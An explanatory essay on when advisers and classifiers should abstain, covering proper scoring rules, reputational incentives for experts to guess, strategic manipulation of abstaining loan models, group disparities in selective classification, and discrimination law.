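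The adviser could instead give a probability for every case and leave the threshold to the user. Suppose it reports a probability q that its answer is right. A user with a threshold below q will then use the answer, and a user with a higher threshold will ignore it. Score the adviser with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, averaged over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

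pq − q²/2,

which is highest when q = p. The adviser therefore does best by reporting its true confidence. For any given answer, this score ranks reports in the same way as the Brier score, so a proper scoring rule amounts to testing the adviser at every threshold at once.

A probability is most useful when the question has a few fixed answers, such as "ill" and "healthy". It is harder to use for a page of text, where some statements may be true and others false. Kalai and colleagues also point out that stating tiny probabilities sounds unnatural, such as when a chatbot says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

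### The user's threshold

A penalty for wrong answers makes the adviser abstain at the examiner's threshold, which may not suit the user. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity, and that overstating the capacity is worse than a small mistake in a student's revision notes. They quote OpenAI's published ranking, which puts a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 100%, so it doesn't determine when a model should abstain.

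The right threshold also depends on the fallback. Suppose a nurse asks a program for the dose of a drug. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9. If the program abstains, the result is worth f on average. The program should answer when p − 9(1 − p) > f, or

p > (9 + f)/10.

| What happens if the program abstains | Value of f | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist gives the right dose after a short delay | 0.8 | 98% |
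| The patient goes without the drug and is no worse off | 0 | 90% |
| The patient goes without the drug and becomes much sicker | −4 | 50% |

The question and the harm from an error are the same in each row. A benchmark with a penalty of 9 would train the program for the middle row, so it would answer too often when a pharmacist is available and abstain too often when the patient can't wait.

A single threshold on the probability of being right also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the program in the clinic answers whenever it is more than 80% confident, and the losses are 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a needless treatment and 0.2 for a reliable test. It will call a patient with a 15% risk "healthy", for an expected loss of 0.6, although abstaining and ordering the test would have limited the loss to 0.2.

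To get the right abstentions in this clinic, the examiner needs a different penalty for each mistake. Compared with the test, a right answer of either kind saves 0.2, a wrong "healthy" adds 3.8, and a wrong "ill" adds 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a wrong "healthy" should therefore lose 19 points and a wrong "ill" should lose 4. The program will then abstain when the risk is from 5% to 80%, as Chow's rule requires.

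## Why do experts with a reputation to protect avoid saying "I don't know"?

Many experts never face an explicit penalty for a wrong answer. A consultant's clients hear her claims, perhaps see how things turn out, and judge how competent she is. Their opinion determines whether she gets more work. In economic models of this situation, her *reputation* is the probability her clients assign to her being competent.

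A reasonable audience is limited in how strongly it can discourage an expert from guessing, because it lowers its opinion of the expert only as far as the evidence justifies. An examiner, by contrast, can announce a 3-point penalty for wrong answers and apply it regardless of what a mistake suggests about the candidate.

### Telling people what they expect

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants to look well informed and whose audience later sees the outcome. In a simple version of the model, half of all economists produce analyses that are right 90% of the time, and the other half produce analyses that are right 50% of the time. The economists don't know which kind they are. Everyone initially puts the chance of a recession at 20%, and then one economist's analysis points to a recession.

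The average analysis is right 70% of the time, so she should now put the chance of a recession at 37%. If the audience assumes her forecast reports what her analysis found, her reputation will be 0.64 if the forecast turns out right and 0.17 if it turns out wrong. Her expected reputation is therefore 0.34 if she forecasts a recession and 0.47 if she forecasts no recession, so she forecasts no recession. She would have done the same if her analysis had pointed to no recession, so an audience that understands her incentives learns nothing from her forecast.

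The loss falls on whoever needed the advice. Suppose a finance minister loses 1 unit by preparing for a recession that doesn't come and 3 units by failing to prepare for one that does. If his economist is honest, he prepares whenever her analysis points to a recession, and his expected loss is 0.42. If she always forecasts calm, he never prepares, and his expected loss is 0.60.

When an analysis can have only two results, an expert can report honestly if the outcome is uncertain enough, which in this example means an initial probability between 30% and 70%. Most real analyses are more finely graded, and for these Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, apart from special cases, an expert can't credibly pass on everything she knows. If the audience took her forecast at face value, she would gain by changing it a little. In their main examples, she moves it towards what people already expect, because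 extreme forecasts are more likely to come from poor information.

The audience takes this into account, so it believes only cruder messages. In one example with normal distributions, the expert can credibly say whether a figure will be above or below the expected one, but not by how much. The vagueness doesn't help experts on average, because their reputations must average out to what the audience believed at the start.

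One exception is an expert whose information is either exactly right or pure noise, because any report that departs from it has no chance of being exactly right. Another is when all outcomes seem equally likely beforehand, so there is no expected answer to move towards.

All of this assumes that the audience understands how experts adjust their reports. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the temptation to adjust reports can still explain what happens in practice when the audience is less rational. They cite experiments by Cai and Wang on a simpler game, in which the adviser and the listener prefer different decisions and the adviser isn't concerned with reputation. The temptation to mislead affected the results of that game even among very experienced players.

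### Two reasons for having no answer

The economist in the example always has some evidence to report. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) considers experts who may have none. In the paper's running example, the head of an environmental agency asks whether a chemical is harmful. A competent expert finds the answer if the research settles the question, and otherwise recognizes that nobody can know. An incompetent expert learns nothing in either case and can't tell whether the question was answerable.

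Suppose half of experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not. Of 100 experts, 20 are competent and have an answer, 30 are competent but face an unanswerable question, and 50 are incompetent. If they are all honest, the 20 give their answers and the other 80 say "I don't know". Only 30 of those 80 are competent, so admitting ignorance lowers an expert's reputation from 0.5 to 30/80 = 0.375.

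Suppose the agency later learns whether each claim was true, but nothing else. An expert who doesn't know the answer and guesses has an even chance of being right, and a right guess would make the agency certain that the expert is competent. Even if the agency took a wrong guess as proof of incompetence, guessing would give the expert an expected reputation of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is better than 0.375.

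Backus and Little argue that the agency can't justify such a harsh view. A competent expert facing an unanswerable question has the same chance of guessing right as an incompetent one, and so the same reasons to guess. A wrong guess shows only that the expert had no answer, as "I don't know" would, so she loses nothing by guessing, even when claims are checked. Her reputation after a wrong guess should be at least 0.375, and guessing therefore earns at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.69.

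When all 80 guess, a correct claim is less impressive because many correct claims are lucky. A correct claim now gives an expert a reputation of 0.58, and a wrong one gives 0.375. Guessers average 0.48, which is still better than the reputation they would get by saying "I don't know."

### Checking the question

Suppose instead that the agency learns whether the question was answerable, but not whether the claim was true. If the question was unanswerable, saying "I don't know" now leaves the expert's reputation at 0.5, since no expert could have done better. If the question was answerable, saying "I don't know" proves her incompetent. Making a confident claim about an unanswerable question also proves her incompetent.

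A competent expert without an answer knows that the question is unanswerable. She earns 0.5 by admitting it and nothing by guessing, so she admits it. An incompetent expert doesn't know what the check will show. Admitting ignorance earns her 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average, while guessing earns 0.4, because 40% of questions are answerable and nobody checks her answer. Some incompetent experts will therefore guess. As more of them do, a confident claim helps an expert's reputation less and "I don't know" helps it more, until both earn the same when incompetent experts guess 20% of the time.

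If the agency checks both the claim and the question, a guess succeeds only when the question was answerable and the guess is right. It then earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, less than the 0.3 for admitting ignorance, so every expert is honest. Backus and Little (2018), in the preprint of *I Don’t Know*, work out this case in full. With even odds that the chemical is harmful, honesty lasts as long as the share of answerable questions is no higher than

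c/(c + 1/2),

where c is the share of competent experts. Here the limit is 50%.

The model also measures how much the agency benefits from honesty. The agency chooses how strictly to regulate, from 0 to 1. The correct level is 1 if the chemical is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the value of the decision is 1 minus the squared distance between the chosen level and the correct one. With no advice, the agency's best choice is 0.5, which gives a value of 0.75.

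| What the agency learns afterwards | Competent experts without an answer | Incompetent experts | Average value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guess | Guess | 0.760 |
| Whether the claim was true | Guess | Guess | 0.760 |
| Whether the question was answerable | Admit ignorance | Admit ignorance 80% of the time | 0.783 |
| Both | Admit ignorance | Admit ignorance | 0.800 |

Honest advice adds 0.05 to the value of the decision. When everyone without an answer guesses, advice adds only 0.01, because the agency has to discount good answers along with bad ones. Checking whether questions were answerable recovers most of the difference. These are the best outcomes the experts can sustain. Another outcome is always possible, in which the agency ignores the experts and they have no reason to say anything useful. The table also assumes that experts care at least slightly about the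 decision. If they didn't, competent experts in the first and third rows would have no reason to reveal the answers they have.

Making more questions answerable can make decisions worse. If a third of questions are answerable and the agency checks only whether a question is answerable, every expert is honest and the average value is 0.792. When the share rises to 40%, competent experts know more, but some incompetent experts start to guess, and the average value falls to 0.783. If more than two-thirds of questions are answerable, incompetent experts always guess, so anyone who says "I don't know" must be competent.

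### How far the result can be trusted

The claim that checking predictions never makes experts honest assumes that the agency won't treat every wrong claim as proof of incompetence, because that belief would be unjustified. If it did, and 80% of experts were competent instead of 50%, admitting ignorance would give a reputation of 0.71 and guessing would give an average of only 0.5, so experts would be honest. Backus and Little acknowledge that a more permissive definition of equilibrium allows this outcome, but they reject it because it requires the agency to treat two kinds of expert differently when both have the same reasons to guess.

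The argument about how an audience should reason is persuasive, but people may still judge a wrong forecaster harshly. An expert who expects that will say "I don't know" more often than the model predicts.

Backus and Little also suggest checking how hard the question was. One way is peer review, in which other experts judge, before anyone knows the answer, whether a study could answer its question. A decision maker could also ask a second expert only how solid the evidence is. Sometimes events reveal the difficulty, as when an election turns out so close that nobody could have predicted the winner. The 2018 version adds that organizations may do better when experts are managed by other experts, particularly if their questions are hard.

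The calculation assumes that this check is always right. A reviewer who also has a reputation to protect may be just as reluctant to admit that she can't tell whether the question was answerable. Backus and Little recommend giving different advisers different incentives. For example, an agency could pay a flat fee to an expert whom it is unlikely to hire again, since she has less to lose by admitting ignorance. But she also has less reason to do the work.

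### Waiting for the right moment to speak

Financial analysts and political commentators can hide their ignorance by staying silent more easily than an expert who has been asked a direct question, because nobody expects a forecast from them on any particular day. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) studies when such people choose to speak. In its model, an expert learns the outcome of a future event at some random time, or possibly never, and a "quack" never learns anything. Each can make at most one forecast before the event.

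In a two-period version, half of the analysts are experts. An expert has a 50% chance of learning the outcome in the first period and, failing that, a 50% chance in the second. The outcome is a coin toss, and everybody sees it at the end. Analysts are paid for their reputation in both periods, and pay rises steeply as reputation nears its maximum. In the table, pay is the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert, so an analyst with a reputation of 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1) earns four times as much as one with a reputation of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1).

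| What the analyst does | Reputation after the first period | Reputation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the first period and is right | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Forecasts in the second period and is right | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Forecasts in either period and is wrong | 0.49 or 0.51 | 0 |
| Never forecasts | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Making a forecast lowers an analyst's reputation at first, while staying silent raises it. An expert who already knows the outcome in the first period will speak at once only if a correct early forecast leaves her better off in the end than a correct late one. Quacks want that larger benefit too, so they will spread their guesses over both periods only if speaking early has a drawback, which is a lower reputation until the outcome is known. Because the audience's beliefs must average 0.5, silence must then raise an analyst's reputation.

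Quacks therefore speak slightly more often than experts do, and the gap grows with time. In the first period 52% of quacks guess, and in the second 59% of those still silent do, so early forecasts are right 74.4% of the time and late ones 73.7%. The difference is small here, but Smirnov and Starkov prove that the pattern holds whenever forecasts arrive on more than one date and experts report what they learn as soon as they can.

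The pattern also depends on how the market rewards reputation. A quack who stays silent can finish with a safe reputation of 0.56, so he will gamble on a forecast only if the rewards for a top reputation are very large. If an analyst's pay were proportional to the probability that he is an expert, forecasts would all come on one agreed date or not at all, instead of being spread over several dates. Smirnov and Starkov argue that real markets often favour stars, and cite evidence that financial analysts with "All-Star" status earn considerably more.

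Studies of company earnings forecasts have found that earlier forecasts were more informative. Some economists explain this by herding, where later analysts copy the first forecast so as not to be wrong alone. In the new model, the same pattern can arise without herding. Since both explanations predict the pattern, we can't tell from these studies which is right.

A silent analyst is slightly more likely than average to be an expert, but users learn nothing about the event from his silence. Users benefit when analysts can report until a later date. More experts have time to learn the outcome, and quacks spread their guesses over more dates, so fewer of them guess on any one date. Smirnov and Starkov prove that the earlier forecasts are then at least as informative as before.

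### Advice that nobody will test

An adviser who has to say something can still avoid being judged by recommending that people do nothing. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an investor who turns down a start-up may never learn whether it would have succeeded. Advice against acting is still a prediction rather than an abstention, but it can protect an expert as silence does. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models an expert whose advice affects how much the audience finds out.

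One of their examples is a film critic reviewing a little-known director. Suppose half of critics judge films correctly 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, and no critic knows which kind he is. The public gives the film a 40% chance of being good and will go to see it unless that chance falls below 25%. The critic judges the film to be good, so he should put the chance that it is good at 61%.

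If people were going to see the film anyway, the critic would recommend it, because his expected reputation would be 0.48 after a good review and 0.43 after a bad one. But if people believe a bad review, they lower their estimate of the chance that the film is good to 22% and stay away. Because they don't see the film, they can judge the critic only by what they already thought of it, and a bad review seems right to them because they already had doubts. His expected reputation after a bad review is now 0.52, so he pans a film that he thinks is probably good.

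Readers who understand this ignore his reviews of such films. If the public always found out how good a film was, reviews would be credible for films with an initial chance of being good between 30% and 70%. When bad reviews can keep people away, the range shrinks to between about 44% and 70%. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because products that people already doubt lose the chance of a credible recommendation.

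A better reputation can make the problem worse. If critics were right only 65% of the time on average, a bad review of the same film would lower its chance of being good to 26%. People would still go and find out whether the critic was right, so he would review the film honestly. When critics are right 70% of the time, a bad review keeps people away, and nobody finds out whether it was wrong. Camara and Dupuis call this the *guru effect*.

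A second critic can solve the problem in this example. If she is honest and just as able, she will probably like the film too. Two conflicting reviews would leave the public's estimate at 40%, and people would go. Because a bad review may no longer hide the film's quality, the first critic's expected reputation from panning it falls from 0.52 to 0.46. His expected reputation from recommending it is still 0.48, so he now does better by giving his honest opinion.

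Adding a second critic can make honest reviews harder to sustain. Camara and Dupuis find that this happens when one bad review isn't enough to keep people away but two together can be. A more direct remedy than competition is to give the audience another way to learn the outcome. Customer reviews can do this for a film or a new product, as long as enough people try it despite the critic's advice.

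## How does abstention affect the people being assessed?

Advisory programs often assess people other than their users, such as loan applicants, defendants or patients. If these people know when a program abstains, they may change the information it receives. A program that is less confident in its predictions for some groups will also abstain on those groups more often.

### Applicants who respond to the rule

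Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, perhaps by borrowing a friend's savings for a month. This is called *strategic manipulation*. Lying on a CV is another example. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies what happens when the program can abstain.

In the model, the bank first announces which scores the program will accept and when it will abstain. Applicants then decide whether to change the score that the program sees. An applicant gains 1 from an acceptance, minus the cost of any manipulation, and gains nothing from a rejection or an abstention. The bank loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each abstention, and it chooses its rule knowing how applicants will respond.

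In the main example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and only applicants above zero are qualified. The program accepts anyone whose observed score is at least zero, but it can abstain when that score is within T of zero. Changing a score by s costs s²/K², so K is the most that anyone will change their score to get a loan.

Consider an example with 400 applicants, K = 1 and c = 0.3. If the program can't abstain, the 100 unqualified applicants with scores between −1 and 0 raise their scores to zero and get loans, which costs the bank 100. If abstention is allowed, the bank does best when the program abstains on every score between −1 and 1. Applicants then need a score of 1 to get a loan. Reaching that score would cost those 100 people more than the loan is worth, so none of them manipulates their score. The program abstains on all of them, and the bank loses 30.

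However, the 100 qualified applicants between 0 and 1, who used to get loans without manipulating, now have to raise their scores to 1. This costs them a third of the loan's value on average, exactly what manipulation cost the unqualified applicants before. Abstention has therefore shifted the cost of manipulation from unqualified applicants to qualified ones without reducing the total. Alkarmi and colleagues recognize that qualified applicants may manipulate, but their measure of manipulation counts only the unqualified.

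The next table uses their formulas for the same 400 applicants, 200 of whom are unqualified, again with c = 0.3.

| Furthest worthwhile move (K) | Can the program abstain? | Bank's loss | Unqualified applicants who manipulate | Total distance they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | Yes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | Yes | 130 | 100 | 250 |
| 5 | No | 200 | 200 | 200 |
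| 5 | Yes | 200 | 200 | 200 to 600 |

When K is 2 or less, abstention always reduces manipulation by unqualified applicants, and if c is below 0.5 it stops it completely. When K is 3, abstention halves the number who manipulate, but each moves 2.5 times as far, so the total distance rises. Abstention starts to raise the total at a K of about 2.8 if c is below 0.5, and at about 2.3 if c is higher. When K is above 4, everyone can reach the score they need, so abstention doesn't help the bank, and a high T only makes applicants spend more.

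Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the bank worse off, whatever the cost of abstaining, because the bank could choose never to abstain. The theorem doesn't cover how applicants fare, and it assumes the bank correctly predicts how they will respond.

The example is weaker evidence for abstention than it looks, because the model fixes the program's pass mark at zero. If the bank with K = 1 could raise the pass mark to 1, the same unqualified applicants would give up and the program would correctly reject them. The bank would lose nothing, compared with 30 under abstention, and qualified applicants would spend the same as before. Abstention substitutes here for a higher pass mark, so its deterrent effect matters mainly to a bank that can't raise the mark.

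The model also leaves out what happens to an applicant after the program abstains. The cost c can cover the bank's expense in reviewing the case, but the applicant never waits for the review or gets a loan from it. Suppose a review always reaches the right decision and waiting for it costs the applicant 0.2. Qualified applicants would then manipulate to avoid a review only if doing so cost them at most 0.2. Of the 100 between 0 and 1, about 45 would manipulate and 55 would wait. Their total cost would fall from 33 to 14, but the bank would have 55 more cases to review.

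The model also assumes that manipulation is equally hard for every applicant, and that nobody can become more creditworthy by, for example, paying off a debt. Suppose instead that poorer applicants can raise their scores by at most 0.5. A poor but qualified applicant with a score of 0.3 would get a loan from a program that never abstains. Under the bank's best rule, this applicant needs a score of 1, can reach only 0.8, and gets no loan.

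### Why the program may fail one group

Abstention can affect groups differently even if nobody manipulates anything. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested programs that abstain when their confidence is low. Average accuracy rose as the programs abstained more on all five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. But accuracy for the group each program served worst sometimes barely rose, and sometimes fell.

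The task for one dataset of chest X-rays was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A program can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It will then miss patients who have fluid but no drain, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues trained their program on 112,100 images, selected so that the presence of a support device, such as a drain, matched the presence of fluid in 90% of them. Only 5,467 images, about 5%, showed fluid without a device. As the program abstained more, its accuracy for this group first rose and then fell. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, the gain never exceeded 10 percentage points until the program was answering so few cases that the figures became unreliable. The researchers deliberately strengthened the link between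 devices and fluid, so the problem may be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

Abstaining on low-confidence cases doesn't help these patients much because the program can be wrong even when its confidence is high. When it detects no drain, it predicts with high confidence that there is no fluid, so it doesn't abstain.

Jones and colleagues give each case a *margin*, the program's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same spread but different centres.

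| Group | Accuracy when the program answers every case | Share answered once it abstains | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In group C, confident wrong answers outnumber confident right ones by more than two to one, so removing the uncertain cases lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if the program initially gets at least half of the group right, and lowers it otherwise.

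The accuracy gap between groups can also widen when abstention improves accuracy for every group, as it does between groups A and B. In one test, a program judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other. When it went from answering every case to answering half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

### When the gap shrinks

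Abstention narrows the gap in accuracy between groups if it catches errors equally well in every group. Suppose a program is right about 90 of 100 people in one group and 60 of 100 in another. If it abstains on half of its wrong answers in each group and on none of its right ones, its accuracy on the remaining people rises to about 95% and 75%, and the gap falls from 30 points to about 20.

Jones and colleagues compared their programs with a benchmark of this kind, which gives the same number of right and wrong answers overall but abstains without regard to group. On all five datasets, the real programs did worse than the benchmark for the worst-served group. Jones and colleagues also prove that a program can match the benchmark at every confidence cut-off only if that group has enough borderline cases. If the group's error rate is four times as high as other people's, as in the last example,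 borderline cases must be at least four times as common in the group.

They then tried *group DRO*, a training method that minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The resulting programs were about equally accurate for every group before abstaining. When they abstained, accuracy for the worst-served group rose at a rate close to the benchmark's, though small gaps remained on the X-rays and on a set of bird photographs. But somebody has to label the group of every training case. For the X-rays, they would have to record whether each patient had a support device, and a hospital that hadn't thought of drains as a problem would have no reason to do so.

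### Later remedies and their costs

A bank or hospital that already has a program may prefer to adjust it rather than retrain it. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, developed a method that changes how a program turns its scores into decisions to meet chosen limits on abstention and group disparities. The method doesn't need new cases with known outcomes. In their tests, moderate abstention avoided the usual loss of accuracy from making a program fairer. But part of the burden moves to the fallback, which has to handle the cases the program abstains on.

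*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that when a program predicts a number, abstaining on the most uncertain cases reduces the average squared error in every group, provided that the program's features capture everything group membership could reveal about the outcome. This condition could easily fail in lending, where a short credit history may mean something different for a recent immigrant than for a longtime resident.

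An organization might instead want the program to abstain equally often on every group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined programs that track what school pupils know and withhold about 20% of their predictions. The programs abstained at rates of 19–22% whatever the pupils' gender, but 15–18% for Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this difference to how hard the pupils are to predict and doesn't consider it unfair. Equal rates would require a separate confidence cut-off for each year group. Teachers would then see less reliable predictions for older pupils, lose some reliable ones for younger pupils, or both.

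Changing how a program measures its confidence can also make coverage more even across groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three programs that label images by scoring how well each possible label fits. They compared a common measure of confidence, the difference between the two highest scores, with the highest score alone. With a target of answering 80% of cases, they measured how far coverage of the least-answered group fell below the average.

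| Effect of using the highest score alone | Birds on land or water backgrounds | Everyday objects in six contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap before | 13 to 22 points | 6 to 10 points |
| Change in the coverage gap | 9 to 18 points narrower | Almost none for one program, 3 to 4 points narrower for the others |
| Change in the overall error rate on answered cases | 1.5 to 2.3 points higher | 3.9 to 4.3 points higher |

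On the bird photographs, the new measure greatly reduced the gap with a modest loss in performance. On the everyday objects, it narrowed the gap less and caused more errors, raising the error rate by 5 to 7 points in the context where that rate was highest.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the new measure with adding random noise to the old one. Noise also evens out coverage, since a program that abstained at random would abstain equally often for every group, but it makes the program worse at catching its own errors. For one of the three programs, the new measure was no better than noise on the everyday objects. This comparison is a useful test for any remedy, because a remedy can easily equalize coverage if it doesn't also have to catch errors.

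Most remedies also depend on choosing the right groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low affects small subgroups most, while researchers usually check fairness only for broad ones. A program might abstain equally often on men and women, and on old and young people, but far more often on older women. The paper proposes judging members of a small subgroup partly by the broader groups they belong to, which avoids some abstentions. This will work badly for a subgroup that differs from those broader groups.

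### Equal accuracy, unequal outcomes

Even if a program's predictions are equally accurate for every group, people in different groups can end up with very different results. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for a loan, and 60 in each group would repay it. The program makes predictions for 80 applicants in group A but only 40 in group B, perhaps because group B's credit records are shorter.

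| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the program answers | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy on those applicants | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Creditworthy applicants who get a loan at once | 42 | 21 |
| Creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejects | 6 | 3 |
| Creditworthy applicants on whom it abstains | 12 | 36 |

A report on only the answered cases would show no difference between the groups. In both groups, the program also wrongly rejects one in eight of the creditworthy applicants it answers. But creditworthy applicants in group B are three times as likely to depend on the fallback. The next table shows how this affects the total benefit to the 60 creditworthy applicants in each group, counting an immediate loan on normal terms as 1.

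| Fallback | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| A review that makes the right decision after a delay costing the applicant 0.2 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| A more expensive loan, worth 0.5 | 48 | 39 |
| No loan | 42 | 21 |

With the slow but accurate review, the groups do almost equally well. More people in group B get a loan (57 compared with 54), because the review corrects mistakes the program would have made. If there is no fallback, group B gets half as much as group A. The two groups do equally well when the fallback is worth 0.875 to a creditworthy applicant, which equals the chance of a loan for those the program answers. Abstention therefore harms the group with lower coverage only if the fallback is worse for its members than an answer from the program.

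Abstention can harm patients as well as loan applicants, for example if clinicians miss more treatments when a program abstains. It can also leave existing inequality in place. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that allowing programs to abstain reduced their errors but didn't make their predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

### A slower process as a legal harm

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, apply UK discrimination law to this problem. Applicants from groups with little data in past lending records are more likely to get uncertain predictions. If the program abstains on them, they wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this counts as a disadvantage in itself, even if two equally creditworthy applicants eventually get the same decision.

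They think abstention is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty is not a close enough stand-in for race or sex. It could be *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to prevent wrong decisions, but it would have to show that human review prevents them and that a less harmful alternative would not be enough.

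Sargeant and colleagues prefer an alternative called *selective friction*, in which the decision maker always sees the prediction, but uncertain predictions carry a yellow warning flag. Everyone then goes through the same process, and nobody loses the information in the prediction. However, a loan officer might distrust an uncertain but favourable prediction because of the flag and reject the applicant. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues, who found that most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. Sargeant and colleagues therefore argue for flags mainly on legal grounds and leave open whether flags improve decisions.

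The case for abstention is stronger in criminal sentencing, where a judge's unaided decision is the normal procedure. Withholding an uncertain risk score gives the defendant the same process that everyone had before the program existed. Whether the defendant benefits depends on the judge. Warnings have a mixed record here too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires five written warnings on reports from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the program and tend to anchor on its score.

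The people who set an abstention rule usually aren't the ones who have to wait for a review. Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, and a review as a loss of 0.1 to the bank. Under Chow's rule, the program should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%. If the bank also counted the applicant's loss of 0.2 from waiting, the threshold would rise to 30%. An applicant whose prediction has a 20% chance of error would wait for a review under the first threshold but get an immediate answer under the second.
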